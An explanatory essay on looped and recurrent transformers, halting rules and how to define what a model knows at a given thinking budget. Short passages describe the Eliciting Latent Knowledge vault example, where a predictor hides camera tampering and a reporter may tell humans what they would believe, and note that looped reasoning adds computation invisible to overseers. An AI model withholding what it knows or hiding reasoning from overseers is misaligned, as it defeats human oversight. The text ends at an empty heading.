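# Latent recurrent reasoning and what a model knows when its thinking time varies

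## What does it mean for a language model to know something within one forward pass?

Latent recurrent reasoning is a way for a neural network to think longer without writing anything down. The network repeats some of its own layers, or feeds its internal vectors back in as new input, before it produces a word. Most language models instead write more text first when a problem needs more thought. People studying what a model knows usually fix how much text it may write, or how many times the network may run, before it has to answer, but a network that thinks silently can think for longer without changing either number.

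### From tokens to a chain of thought

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a whole word, part of a word or a single character. Most modern models are transformers, a type of network that Quanta Magazine's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language* explains in plain terms. A transformer converts each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer combines information from different token positions and outputs one vector per position, called a hidden state. After the last layer, the readout turns the last hidden state into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to prediction.

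A language model writes a sentence by picking a token, adding it to the end of the input and running the whole network again. Each new token therefore takes one forward pass, as *Cheaply Evaluating Inference Efficiency Metrics for Autoregressive Transformer APIs* (2023) explains, so in an ordinary transformer the number of tokens generated is roughly the number of passes. Before answering, reasoning models write out their working as tokens, called a chain of thought, and read it back in as input. This makes them a good deal more accurate.

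A transformer can do only a little computation in sequence before each token. A forty-layer model applies the same forty layers to "What is the capital of France?" and to a chess puzzle. Each layer does many computations in parallel, but layer 12 cannot use a result first computed in layer 30. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) makes this limit precise using complexity theory. It defines the depth of a computation as the longest chain of simple operations in the shallowest circuit that performs it, excluding circuits so large that they amount to lookup tables. For one forward pass of a transformer, the paper's upper bound on this depth grows in proportion to the number of layers and only logarithmically with the length of the text.

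The limited depth of a forward pass probably restricts what a model can compute. Under conjectures that most complexity theorists accept, low-depth circuits cannot solve some problems that a computer can solve in reasonable time. One of these is planning in Markov decision processes, a standard model of sequential decisions under uncertainty. In an ordinary transformer, information moves up from layer to layer or across to later positions, and it can get from a late layer back to an early one only if the model writes a token and reads it in again. Larger models have not loosened this constraint much so far. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across models with public weights, its version of the serial depth measure closely follows the layer count and has grown slowly in recent years.

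### A predictor that knows more than its cameras show

The modern form of the question about knowledge comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. In its main example, an AI system runs the machinery of a vault that holds a diamond. The core of the system is a predictor, a model that takes in the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many action sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to a human.

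Some action sequences look good because they tamper with the camera. The predictor must somehow represent the tampering to predict the footage correctly, even though the footage shows no sign of it. This is latent knowledge, which is information that a model holds or uses internally and may not state. Christiano and his co-authors propose to elicit it with a reporter, an extra output attached to the predictor's internal computation that answers questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

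The obvious way to train a reporter is on easy cases, where the human labellers are sure what happened, but two very different reporters fit those cases equally well. The direct translator puts what the predictor has computed into human terms, while the human simulator reports what a person would believe after watching the footage. Their answers differ only where the footage fools people, which is where an honest answer matters most. If the labellers ever make a mistake, training will even favour the simulator, because it reproduces the mistake.

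All this assumes that one can tell what the predictor knows. The report's formal goal is that the model should never give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another, but Christiano and colleagues admit that they have no definition of "knows". Instead, they list signs of knowledge. The question should concern something real, with observable effects that humans roughly understand. Some feature of the model's computation should track that thing robustly, and the tracking should be part of why the model achieves a low loss (the error score that training pushes down). Beyond that, they rely on human judgment. They defend this because every approach proposed at the time failed in cases where nobody would dispute whether the model knew the answer.

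That was reasonable for the paper's purposes. The signs helpfully tie knowledge to computation that the model does, but they set no limit on time, so they leave open how much computation the model may do before a result counts as something it worked out rather than something it knew. The paper comes close to this issue when it describes a hypothetical predictor with a "scratchspace" for running further algorithms, and it allows that those algorithms could build up latent knowledge of their own.

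### Too much and too little

One simple answer is that a model knows whatever follows from the facts it has stored. The standard logic of knowledge leads straight there. In that logic, an agent knows a statement if the statement is true in every possible world that the agent cannot rule out. Suppose the agent knows p, and also knows that p implies q. Then both hold in all of those worlds, so q holds in all of them too, and the agent knows q. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* calls this principle K, and notes that anyone who uses this kind of semantics has to accept it. Apply it repeatedly and the agent knows every consequence of what it knows. This is the problem of logical omniscience. (*Fragmentation and Representation Processing*, a journal article on the subject, prefers "deductively omniscient" for this failing and keeps "logically omniscient" for knowing every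 necessary truth. The possible-worlds account brings both.)

Counting every consequence of a model's stored facts as something it knows is useless for language models. A model that has stored the rules of chess would know whether White can force a win from the opening position, and a model that can multiply would know the prime factors of any number, however large. Every reporter would also count as withholding something, because Christiano and his co-authors require the reporter, their question-answering model, to run in about the same time as the original model, and no model that fast could state all the consequences of the original's stored facts.

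The opposite answer is that a model knows only what it can produce at once. A puzzle in Elga and Rayo's *Fragmentation and information access* (2019) shows why this is wrong for people. Is there an English word that ends in "mt"? Most people need a moment to think of "dreamt", though they have known the word and its spelling for years and learn nothing new in that moment. In a 2026 discussion, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz similarly describes a chess player's failure to see an easy checkmate as "one of access, not ignorance".

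For a language model, the natural reading of "at once" is "within one forward pass", but then whether the model counts as knowing something depends on how many layers its developers happened to choose. A model may give the wrong answer if it has to reply immediately and the right one after twenty tokens of working, with no new information from outside. It seems unreasonable to say that this model doesn't know the answer. Even the ideal reporter needs some time. In one of the report's illustrations, the predictor records what is at each position in space, so the direct translator has to search the positions for the diamond before it can say whether the diamond is in the vault or out of the country.

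### Knowing at a budget

The usual remedy is to specify how much thinking a model gets when describing what it knows. As a working definition, a model knows the answer to a question at budget b, when asked in a given way, if it reliably gives that answer within b forward passes or b written tokens.

The "way of asking" comes from philosophy. Elga and Rayo describe a man who can immediately say that Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H when asked where she lives, but can't answer when asked who lives in 23-H. They represent a mind like his as a table in which each row pairs an "elicitation condition", a situation that calls for information, with the information available in that situation. Their later paper, *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), adds that successive batches of obvious logical information become available as an agent's attention shifts, so the agent can reason competently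 without having had every conclusion from the start.

The idea of a budget comes from machine learning. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) writes p(a | q, b) for the probability that a model gives answer a to question q after the first b tokens of its chain of thought. To measure this, experimenters cut the reasoning off after b tokens, typically add a marker that ends the thinking phase, and sample an answer. As for "reliably", *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) defines a model's expected success rate relative to a stated protocol, set of tasks, surrounding software and budget, among other conditions. It treats the measured rate as a fact about that configuration "rather than an intrinsic property of the model". Its budgets count reasoning and answer tokens together, and the basic budget for mathematics and programming is 131,072 tokens.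 Combined with the access table, the two papers give most of a theory of knowledge, though neither offers one itself.

The definition avoids both failures. Perfect chess stays unknown at any feasible budget, and questions like the "dreamt" one count as known at a small b, though perhaps not at b = 1. The definition also doesn't require settling whether the answer was stored in the model beforehand. Elga and Rayo borrow the analogy of book buyers who care only that a book ships quickly, not whether the seller had it in a warehouse or printed it on demand.

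The definition needs a threshold for "reliably", and on a yes-or-no question a model that guesses will be right half the time. Accuracy also doesn't always rise with the budget, because a forced cut can land in the middle of a mistake that the model would have corrected a few tokens later. Interpreting "within b" to allow stopping early partly solves this, because a model that can answer in 50 tokens can then also answer within 200.

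The more serious worry, which the vault example was meant to illustrate, is about models that have an answer and do not give it. Whether such a model knows the answer depends on what the phrase "under a given way of asking" covers. If it covers only questions typed into the model, the predictor with the tampered camera knows nothing about the tampering, because it outputs only footage. If it also covers attaching a reporter, the predictor knows about the tampering when asked through a direct translator but not when asked through a human simulator. This seems right, but it does not help us find out which of the two reporters we have.

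### Eight lockers

Suppose there are sixteen numbered lockers, and each contains a slip of paper with the number of another locker. Two language models have memorised all sixteen slips, and either can say at once what is in any single locker. The question is this: start at locker 3, go to the locker named on its slip, and carry on until you have followed eight slips. Where do you end up? The trail runs 3, 11, 6, 14, 2, 9, 16, 5, 12, so the answer is locker 12. It takes eight lookups in a chain, because a solver who follows the trail has no reason to open locker 14 until the slip in locker 6 points there. (A wide network could take a shortcut: work out for all sixteen lockers at once where two slips lead, then four, then eight. Suppose that neither model has learned it.)

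Suppose also that either model can do four lookups in one trip through its layers. The first model is an ordinary transformer. Its first forward pass reaches locker 2 and outputs "2". Its second pass starts from that token, follows the remaining four slips and outputs "12". The second model is a looped transformer, which applies the same block of layers several times within a single forward pass. It goes through its layers twice, passing locker 2 without outputting anything, and its first token is "12".

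Both models know the answer at b = 2, but only the looped model knows it at b = 1. They store the same sixteen facts, and each does eight lookups by running through its layers twice. They differ because the ordinary model writes its intermediate result in its output, while the looped model keeps it in a hidden state.

This difference matters for some purposes. A person who oversees the first model can read the "2" and check it. The two processes also differ somewhat as computation. *CoTFormer* (2023) notes that writing a chain of thought resembles running a deeper model whose layers share their weights, except that each written thought can look back directly at the earlier ones, which simply repeating layers doesn't allow. But these are differences in how the models reach locker 12 and in who can watch them do it. Elga and Rayo wanted attributions of information to be comparable across minds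 built very differently, and their example is a bar full of alien species. A definition that counts tokens or passes doesn't allow that comparison even between two transformers.

The looped model raises a further difficulty, even with no second model to compare it to. If it goes through its layers once, it gets no further than locker 2. If it goes through them twice, it reaches locker 12, and with four loops it could follow sixteen slips. In each case it runs one forward pass and writes one token, so b no longer measures how much thinking the model has done. Whether the model knows the answer at b = 1, under the definition, therefore depends on how many times it loops.

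## How does a looped transformer do more thinking inside a single pass?

A looped transformer does more computation in one forward pass by sending its hidden states through the same layers repeatedly. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues give a clear example in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025). Their model, Huginn, has 3.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and they trained it from scratch on 800 billion tokens.

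### Opening layers, repeated block, closing layers

Huginn has two opening layers, which run once and turn the input tokens into vectors. A block of four layers then runs over and over. Two closing layers take whatever the block produced last, run once, and end in the readout. Written out, with x for the input text and r for the number of iterations, the whole model is:

- e = P(x)
- s₀ = random noise
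- sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i from 1 to r
- p = C(sᵣ)

P is the opening layers, R is the repeated block, C is the closing layers, and p gives a probability for each possible next token. The state s holds a vector of 5,280 numbers for each token position and is the only thing passed from one iteration to the next. The block also receives e, the output of the opening layers, at every iteration. A learned matrix merges the two vectors at each position into one, and the block's four layers process the result as ordinary transformer layers do, with each position attending to earlier ones.

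The block receives e again on every iteration, so the state doesn't have to preserve the question and has room for intermediate results. In the locker puzzle, e would carry the instruction to start at locker 3 and follow eight slips. After one iteration, the state would have to record locker 2 and that four slips remain. The block uses the same weights on every iteration and the formula doesn't include an iteration number, so any record of progress has to be in the state.

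Huginn's loop carries information from late layers back to early ones without writing a token. The output of the block's fourth layer becomes the input to its first layer in the next iteration. With r = 32 iterations, each token goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers in series, though the model stores only 8. The user can nearly double this depth by doubling r. No readable text is produced between these layers, so all 132 add to the model's opaque serial depth, the longest run of serial steps with no human-readable intermediate.

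### How the number of iterations becomes a choice

Geiping and colleagues drew the number of iterations at random for each batch of training text, from a distribution with a mean of 32 that usually gives fewer and occasionally gives many more. The training loss measures the error of the prediction made when the loop stops, which pushes the block towards states that the closing layers can use at any point and that further iterations don't spoil. Always running 32 iterations wouldn't specifically train the network to have a usable state after 10, or to keep a good one intact until 50.

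The exact distribution seems to matter only a little. Across seven distributions tested on small models, perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) ranged from 12.97 to 13.33, and the team picked the best one.

After training, the user sets r, the number of iterations. On the ARC challenge set, which consists of multiple-choice science questions where guessing scores 25%, Huginn scores 28% with 4 iterations and 38% with 32. Accuracy then stays within about a point of 38% up to 1,024 iterations, which amounts to 4,100 layers in series. The loop therefore remains stable far outside its training range, but the extra iterations don't improve accuracy on this test.

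### What an iteration costs

Each iteration adds four layers' worth of computing, and these layers cannot run in parallel with the earlier ones because they need their results. On a single graphics processor, Huginn generated 1,327 tokens per second at 4 iterations, 726 at 8, 380 at 16 and 201 at 32. Multiplying each speed by the number of layers in series gives roughly 26,000 every time, so the cost follows the unrolled depth almost exactly. OLMo-7B, an ordinary model with twice as many parameters, managed 917 tokens per second on the same test. (Geiping and colleagues had not optimised their code for speed.)

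Running the loop longer takes no extra memory for the weights, but it does take more for attention, at least in a simple implementation. When a transformer generates text, it saves vectors for each earlier token so that later tokens can attend to them, and a looped model produces a new set on every iteration. Geiping and colleagues gave the model a fixed number of slots for these vectors, so that with 16 slots the 17th iteration overwrites the 1st. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, accuracy was 47.2% with 16 slots and 47.1% with 4, compared with 46.6% when every iteration had its own slot.

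With this trick, once the 17th iteration has overwritten the 1st, an early iteration at a new token can read what a much later iteration computed at the previous token. The chain of computation then continues from one forward pass into the next and grows longer than 132 layers. Geiping and colleagues also tried starting each token's state from the previous token's final state instead of random noise, and the model needed one or two fewer iterations on average to settle. In both cases, the number of iterations run on a token understates the computation behind it.

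Training a looped transformer normally takes a lot of memory, because the standard method for adjusting the weights works backwards through every layer application and has to store the intermediate values of all of them. Huginn's training went back through only the last 8 iterations, which kept the memory needed constant even when r was large. The forward computation still had to be done in full, and training Huginn took nearly as many operations as training an ordinary transformer with 32 billion parameters, about nine times Huginn's size.

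### From the Universal Transformer to Ouro

The idea is almost as old as the transformer. In *Universal Transformers*, Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018) replaced the usual stack of different layers with one shared block that revises the vectors for all positions in parallel, as many times as required. They wanted to fix a weakness of ordinary transformers, which failed at simple tasks such as copying a string longer than those in training. Earlier recurrent networks applied the same weights to one word after another, whereas the Universal Transformer applies them repeatedly to the whole text. Before each step, it adds a signal to the vectors that encodes the position and the step number, so its block, unlike Huginn's, receives the step number directly.

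Dehghani and colleagues also offered an optional halting rule for each position, borrowed from Alex Graves's 2016 adaptive computation time. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) recounts that many later versions dropped the halting and kept only the shared weights, and that the lines of work came back together in 2025 and 2026. Before then, sharing weights served mainly to make models smaller.

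Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, scaled up the design in a family of models called Ouro. The team, led from ByteDance, trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, almost ten times Huginn's total. Ouro has no separate opening and closing layers. It turns tokens into vectors, runs its entire stack of layers four times and then applies the readout. The smaller model has 1.4 billion parameters and 24 layers, so four loops make 96 layers in series. The larger has 2.6 billion parameters and 48 layers, which makes 192. Zhu and colleagues report that the two match ordinary models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, respectively, on most benchmarks.

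The two systems also train their readouts differently. During training, Ouro's readout makes a prediction after each of its four loops, and the loss combines the four errors, weighted by a small learned gate that estimates where the loop should stop. Ouro is therefore trained so that a prediction can be read from its intermediate states. Huginn's closing layers are trained only on the state after the last loop.

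Ouro's users have less freedom to choose the number of loops. In *Solve the Loop*, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) cite it as a model whose accuracy declines when it runs more loops than it did in training. Variable depth also complicated reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and training rewards the good ones, because the standard software for generating text quickly assumes that every token takes the same route through the network. Zhu and colleagues tried two ways around this, and neither improved the model.

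### Putting a loop into an existing model

Huginn and Ouro had loops from the start of their training. *Encode, Think, Decode* (Koishekenov, Lipani and Cancedda, 2025), from FAIR (Meta's AI research laboratory) and University College London, added one to a model that was already mostly trained. That model was OLMo 2 1B, an ordinary 16-layer model whose weights, data and training recipe are public.

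Koishekenov and colleagues first had to decide which layers to repeat. For each layer, they measured the angle between its input and output hidden states, averaged over a sample of web text. The angle shrinks quickly over the first seven layers, stays about level for the next four, and grows again over the last five. Earlier work had found that removing layers with small angles hurt performance on reasoning tasks but hardly affected recall of facts. They therefore took the four level layers to be where the model reasons, and chose those as the block to repeat.

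They then took the weights from the end of the main training stage, which had used 4 trillion tokens, and reran the shorter second stage with the loop in place. That stage uses 50 billion tokens, 1.25% as many. The looped model has no new parameters and is trained on the same data as the original. They ran the stage separately for 2, 3, 4 and 5 iterations, so in the main experiments training fixes the number of iterations for each model, and the user doesn't choose it afterwards.

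More iterations mostly helped, especially in mathematics. But on MATH, a set of competition problems, the versions with 4 and 5 iterations did worse than the original. This small model scores only about 5% on MATH. The layer counts of these models are as follows.

| Model | Opening layers | Repeated block | Closing layers | Iterations | Layers in series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 2 | 4 | 2 | 32 | 132 |
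| Ouro 1.4B | 0 | 24 | 0 | 4 | 96 |
| Ouro 2.6B | 0 | 48 | 0 | 4 | 192 |
| OLMo 2 1B with a loop | 7 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 32 |

Each iteration of the larger Ouro contains twelve times as many layers as an iteration of Huginn, so comparing the two models by iterations alone would be misleading.

### Why loops are unstable to train

Huginn's final training run was the third attempt. In the first, the state at every token position turned into nearly the same vector, because each iteration mixes information between positions and repeating this many times removed almost all the differences. For the second attempt, Geiping and colleagues changed the scaling of the inputs, the normalisation and the way the block merges e with the state. The differences between positions survived, but the model's predictions were equally good with 1 iteration and with 32, because the block had learned early to ignore the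 incoming state. The third attempt worked after they restored the first attempt's normalisation, which rescales the vectors before and after each part of a layer, and cut the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) to a tenth.

The second failure shows that counting iterations can be a misleading way to measure thinking. That model ran its loop 32 times, which took 32 times the compute in the block, but it made no use of the extra computation.

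Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, offer a simple account of what goes wrong. They rewrite one iteration as

hₜ₊₁ = A·hₜ + B·e + N(hₜ, e)

where h is the state, A and B are matrices and N stands for everything nonlinear that the transformer layers do. If one ignores N, the behaviour depends on A. Suppose that the state is a single number and A multiplies it by 1.1. After 32 iterations, it will be about 21 times its starting size, before counting anything the input adds. If A multiplies it by 0.9, only about 3% of the starting value remains, and the state settles at a level that the input determines. If A is exactly 1, nothing shrinks, and every iteration adds another copy of the input's contribution.

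Earlier looped models sat on the wrong side of this line or had nothing to keep them off it. Adding e to the state, as some of them do, amounts to A = 1. Joining the two vectors and multiplying by a learned matrix, as Huginn does, leaves A free to take any value. When Prairie and colleagues tracked A during training, the runs that diverged had learned a value of 1 or more, and the runs that converged had stayed below 1. (For a matrix, the relevant value is its spectral radius, the size of its largest eigenvalue.)

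Leaving out N is a drastic simplification, since N contains all of the model's attention and most of its learned behaviour. The match between A and divergence still makes the account convincing, and the remedy that follows from it worked. The paper's model, also called Parcae, computes A with a formula that can only give multipliers between 0 and 1. Of the five learning rates tested, a plain looped model trained successfully only at the lowest, a version with Huginn's style of normalisation at the lowest two, and Parcae at all five.

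Even with the constraint on A, loss spikes still appeared late in long runs, and Prairie and colleagues dealt with these by normalising the input e. They also changed how the number of iterations is chosen in training. Huginn used one random number for a whole batch, while Parcae draws a separate one for each text, which gives a better sample of depths at every step. In a 140-million-parameter model, this sampling change cut the loss at a single iteration from 8.99 to 3.38 and left the loss at 8 iterations almost unchanged.

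Zhu and colleagues dealt with instability in Ouro more bluntly. They trained on the first 3 trillion tokens with 8 loops, saw spikes in the loss, and used 4 loops from then on. They suspect that small disturbances grow as the training signal passes back through the same weights many times. The larger Ouro supports this a little. Its 48 layers and 4 loops make it 192 layers deep, as deep as the abandoned setting of 24 layers and 8 loops, but it trained without the same trouble, so total depth doesn't seem to have been the problem. However, Zhu and colleagues also raised the batch size and weakened one of the terms in the loss, which may also have helped.

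Once training was stable, Prairie and colleagues could measure how many iterations are worth having. For a 140-million-parameter model, the best average number of training iterations rose from 2 to 10 as they increased the computing budget 64-fold, with the amount of data rising as well. After training, extra iterations reduce the loss along a curve that flattens out:

L(T) = L∞ + Z·e^(−zT)

Here T is the number of iterations at test time, L∞ is the lower limit that the loss approaches as T increases, and Z and z are fitted constants. Most of the improvement comes before T reaches the average number of iterations used in training. Prairie and colleagues note that earlier work on small artificial tasks found improvement well past that point, but they did not see this in ordinary language modelling. Their largest model has only 1.3 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for much larger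 ones.

The rate z is inversely proportional to the average number of training iterations. A model that averaged 12 iterations in training therefore needs about three times as many iterations to close a given share of its gap as a model that averaged 4. This means the amount of thinking done per iteration can differ even between models with the same architecture and number of parameters.

### Loops with no set length

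Some models do away with the choice of r altogether. Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019), in *Deep Equilibrium Models*, started from the observation that when a network applies the same layers again and again, the state often changes less and less until it stops changing. They called the state at which it stops an equilibrium and defined the model's output as that state. In symbols, it is the z* that satisfies

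z* = f(z*, x)

where f is the block and x the input. A state that the block leaves unchanged is a fixed point. In the locker puzzle, the state "locker 12, no slips left to follow" would be one, since a well-trained block has nothing more to do there.

Running the loop until the state stops changing is one way to find a fixed point, but any method of solving the fixed-point equation will work. For example, repeatedly halving a number and adding 3, starting from 0, gives 3, 4.5, 5.25 and so on towards 6, and takes ten steps to get within 0.01. Newton's method, which uses the slope of the equation to jump to where the solution should be, reaches 6 in one step. The rule that multiplies by 0.9 and adds 0.6 has the same fixed point, but simple repetition takes 61 steps to get equally close. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) states more generally that the number of iterations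 depends on how strongly the network's block pulls states together and on how hard the input is.

Bai and colleagues use a variant of Newton's method that approximates the slope. The solver stops when applying the block again would change the state by less than a set tolerance, or after a maximum number of steps. Their output corresponds to that of a network with infinitely many identical layers, and it doesn't depend on the solver.

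Training uses the same fact. In the halving example, the fixed point is twice the added constant, so raising the constant by 1 raises the fixed point by 2, whatever route the solver took. Bai and colleagues calculate the corresponding change for a whole network from the equilibrium alone, without storing the solver's steps, so training memory stays the same however long the solver runs. On large language-modelling tasks, it fell by up to 88%.

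According to Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, the solver in a deep equilibrium model needs more and more steps as training goes on. Their attractor model gives the solver a better starting point. An ordinary transformer, the backbone, first proposes a complete output vector. A smaller looped module then refines the proposal until it reaches a fixed point, receiving the original proposal again at every step. The loop again stops when it meets a tolerance or reaches a maximum number of steps. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad built attractor models with up to 770 million parameters and report up to 31% less training computation than Parcae.

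Over the course of training, the backbone's proposals moved closer and closer to the fixed point and the solver needed fewer steps, although the model wasn't trained to do this. By the end, the solver could be removed with little loss of accuracy. The paper calls this equilibrium internalisation.

The solver's steps in an equilibrium model can still be counted on each run, and they happen one after another, so the limits on serial computation still apply. If the solver reaches its maximum number of steps before the state settles, the output also depends on where it stopped, and the count matters much as it does in Huginn. If the state does settle, the count depends on the tolerance, the starting point and the solving method, and an engineer can change all three without changing the weights or, beyond a small error, the answer. A trained attractor model can take several refinement steps to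 reach a correct answer, or none.

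## Who decides when the loop stops?

The simplest halting rule is for a person to choose the number of iterations in advance, as with Huginn's r. Every token then gets the same number, and anyone describing what the model knows in one forward pass can also report r.

A convergence test stops the loop when the change between iterations falls below a tolerance, rather than after a fixed number of iterations. Deep equilibrium models stop when the hidden state barely changes, and Huginn can apply the test to its predictions instead. According to *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (Pagadala, 2026), Huginn stops iterating on a token once the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the predictions of two successive iterations falls below 0.0005. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and it is zero when they are identical.

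A learned halting rule adds a small component to the network, usually a single layer, which takes the hidden state as input after each iteration and outputs a score between 0 and 1. A high score favours stopping. With a convergence test or a learned rule, the number of iterations depends on the question, so nobody can know it before the model runs.

### Adaptive computation time

Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, worked with networks that read a sequence one element at a time and carry a state from each element to the next. Such a network normally updates its state once per element. Graves let it update several times before moving on, and added a halting unit that reads the state s after each update:

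hₙ = σ(W·sₙ + b)

W and b are learned, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The network adds up the halting values and stops at the first step N where the total reaches 1 − ε. Graves set the tolerance ε to 0.01. Without it, the network could never stop after a single update, because σ never reaches 1.

The halting values also serve as weights. Each step before the last is weighted by its halting value, and the last step gets the weight needed to bring the total to 1, which Graves calls the remainder, R. The network's output is the weighted average of the outputs at all N steps, and the state it carries to the next element is the weighted average of the N states.

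Suppose the halting values are 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The running total is 0.1, then 0.4, then 0.8, then 1.3, so the network stops at step 4. The remainder is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and the four weights are 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2.

Without a penalty for extra steps, a network trained this way would keep updating for as long as it could, since more steps help it avoid errors. Graves therefore multiplied a ponder cost, N + R, by a time penalty τ and added the result to the training loss. In the example, the ponder cost is 4 + 0.2 = 4.2.

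The cost includes the remainder R because R changes smoothly, while N changes only in whole steps and so gives training no slope to follow. If the third halting value rises from 0.4 to 0.5, the remainder falls to 0.1 and the cost to 4.1. If it rises to 0.59, the total reaches 0.99 at step 3, so the network stops there and the cost drops to 3 + 0.6 = 3.6. Training uses the slope of R and ignores the jumps. The halting value at the last step has no effect, so changing it from 0.5 to 0.9 would leave the weights and the cost the same.

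Graves tested the method on parity, where the network receives 64 numbers at once and must say whether the count of 1s is odd or even. Without extra updates, it got almost 40% of cases wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. With the time penalty τ set to 0.03 or lower, the average error fell below 5%. On Wikipedia text, read one character at a time, the network used more updates at hard-to-predict places such as the spaces between words, but its predictions improved little. Results also depended heavily on τ, which the experimenter must choose by hand.

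Because the output is a weighted average over steps, it is hard to say how long the network thought. In the example it ran four updates, but the average step, using the same weights, was 2.7. The output also may not match what the network would have produced by stopping at any one step. If two equally weighted steps output 0 and 10, and the right answer is 5, the network counts as correct although neither step was. Graves accepted this because neural networks often represent things roughly linearly, so a point halfway between two vectors tends to have properties halfway between theirs. He also expected training to put nearly all the weight on one step, which would make the averaging irrelevant.

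### Drawing the stopping time at random

Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, turned this into a probabilistic model. Their network has the same kind of halting unit, but its output λₙ is the probability of stopping at step n if the network hasn't stopped already. The overall probability of stopping at step n is then

pₙ = λₙ · (1 − λ₁) · (1 − λ₂) · … · (1 − λₙ₋₁)

When the trained network answers a question, it stops with probability λₙ after each step n it reaches. Its answer comes from the step where it stops, with no averaging across steps. Here are the same four halting values under both schemes.

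| Step | Halting value | Weight in adaptive computation time | Probability that PonderNet stops here | Probability that PonderNet has stopped by now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.63 × 0.4 = 0.252 | 0.622 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.378 × 0.5 = 0.189 | 0.811 |

The remaining 0.189 belongs to later steps, which Graves's network would never reach.

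Banino and colleagues had several complaints about the older method. It was unstable in training and sensitive to τ, and using the remainder as a stand-in for the number of steps gave a biased gradient. PonderNet's expected number of steps is an exact sum, 1·p₁ + 2·p₂ and so on, which training can differentiate. The new loss doesn't simply penalise steps, though. It is

L = Σ pₙ · (error of the prediction at step n) + β · KL(p, prior)

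The designer picks the prior, a distribution over stopping times, and β sets how strongly training pulls the network towards it. A designer who expects about ten steps can choose a prior that averages ten, whereas τ does not correspond to a number of steps. In the parity experiments, a network given the ten-step prior still settled on about three steps, and training failed with only one prior, which averaged roughly one step.

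The first term also changes what the network learns to do. Graves's method averages the predictions across steps and scores the average, while PonderNet scores each prediction and averages the errors. If the right answer is 5, a network that outputs 0 at one step and 10 at another can have zero error under Graves's method, but not under PonderNet.

Graves had considered the conditional formula himself, and he explains in a footnote why he dropped it. Networks trained to minimise the expected number of steps learned to set the first halting value just below the threshold and keep the later ones at zero until the step where they actually stopped. Nearly all the probability was then on step 1, so the recorded thinking time was short. The networks also made the output vectors at the last step so large that they dominated the average despite their tiny weight. PonderNet's loss seems to prevent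 this, because the error from a step with 2% of the probability gets a weight of 2%, however large the step's vectors are.

Banino and colleagues trained models on parity problems with 1 to 48 non-zero elements and tested them on problems with 49 to 96. PonderNet was almost perfect and raised its thinking time to about five steps, while Graves's adaptive computation time stayed at chance. On bAbI, a set of 20 question-answering tasks, a transformer with PonderNet solved all 20 in 1,658 steps, compared with 10,161 for the Universal Transformer with adaptive computation time.

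If knowledge means reliably giving the answer within b passes, then whether a model knows an answer can depend on its stopping rule as well as its weights. The looped model from the locker puzzle reaches locker 2 after one iteration and locker 12 after two. Suppose it stays at locker 12 from then on. With the halting values above, PonderNet's rule stops it after one iteration 10% of the time, so it answers "2" in those cases and "12" in the rest. Someone who requires 95% reliability would conclude that the model doesn't know the answer at b = 1, though the same weights would always answer correctly with a fixed two iterations. Graves's rule, with the same halting values, gives locker 12 nine-tenths of the weight and answers "12" every time (assuming that each step scores its own locker equally strongly).

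### Different depths for different tokens

In a transformer, each token position can have its own halting value and stop at its own time. *LT2* (2026), a looped transformer, still uses Graves's threshold with a tolerance of 0.01, and freezes a position's state once its total halting value crosses that threshold.

*Mixture-of-Recursions* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) replaced the threshold with a router, a small scoring layer that sets how many times each token passes through the shared block, up to a fixed maximum. The paper compared expert-choice and token-choice routing. In expert-choice routing, the router scores all tokens still active before each iteration, and only the highest-scoring ones continue. With a maximum of three iterations, all tokens get the first, two-thirds get the second and one-third get the third. In token-choice routing, the router scores each token once, at the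 start, and assigns it one, two or three iterations.

With a maximum of three iterations and the same training compute, expert-choice routing averaged 42.6% on a set of standard benchmarks, compared with 40.0% for token-choice. With a maximum of two iterations, an expert-choice model with 167 million parameters scored 43.1%, while an ordinary transformer with 315 million scored 42.3%.

In the expert-choice version, the designers fix the total number of iterations, an average of two per token when the maximum is three, and the router only distributes them. During training, a token's number of iterations depends on how its score ranks against the others, so the same token could get three iterations in an easy paragraph and one in a hard paragraph. The ranking includes later tokens, which the model won't have when it generates text. Bae and colleagues added a loss term that pushes the scores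 close to 0 or 1, so that the model can pick out the right tokens without seeing the later ones.

They also give an example of a trained router dividing a short text. Content words such as "Drugs" went through three iterations and function words such as "and" through two, while words of middling importance usually got only one. This is a single example, and the ordering is strange if importance sets the depth.

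### Ouro's exit gate

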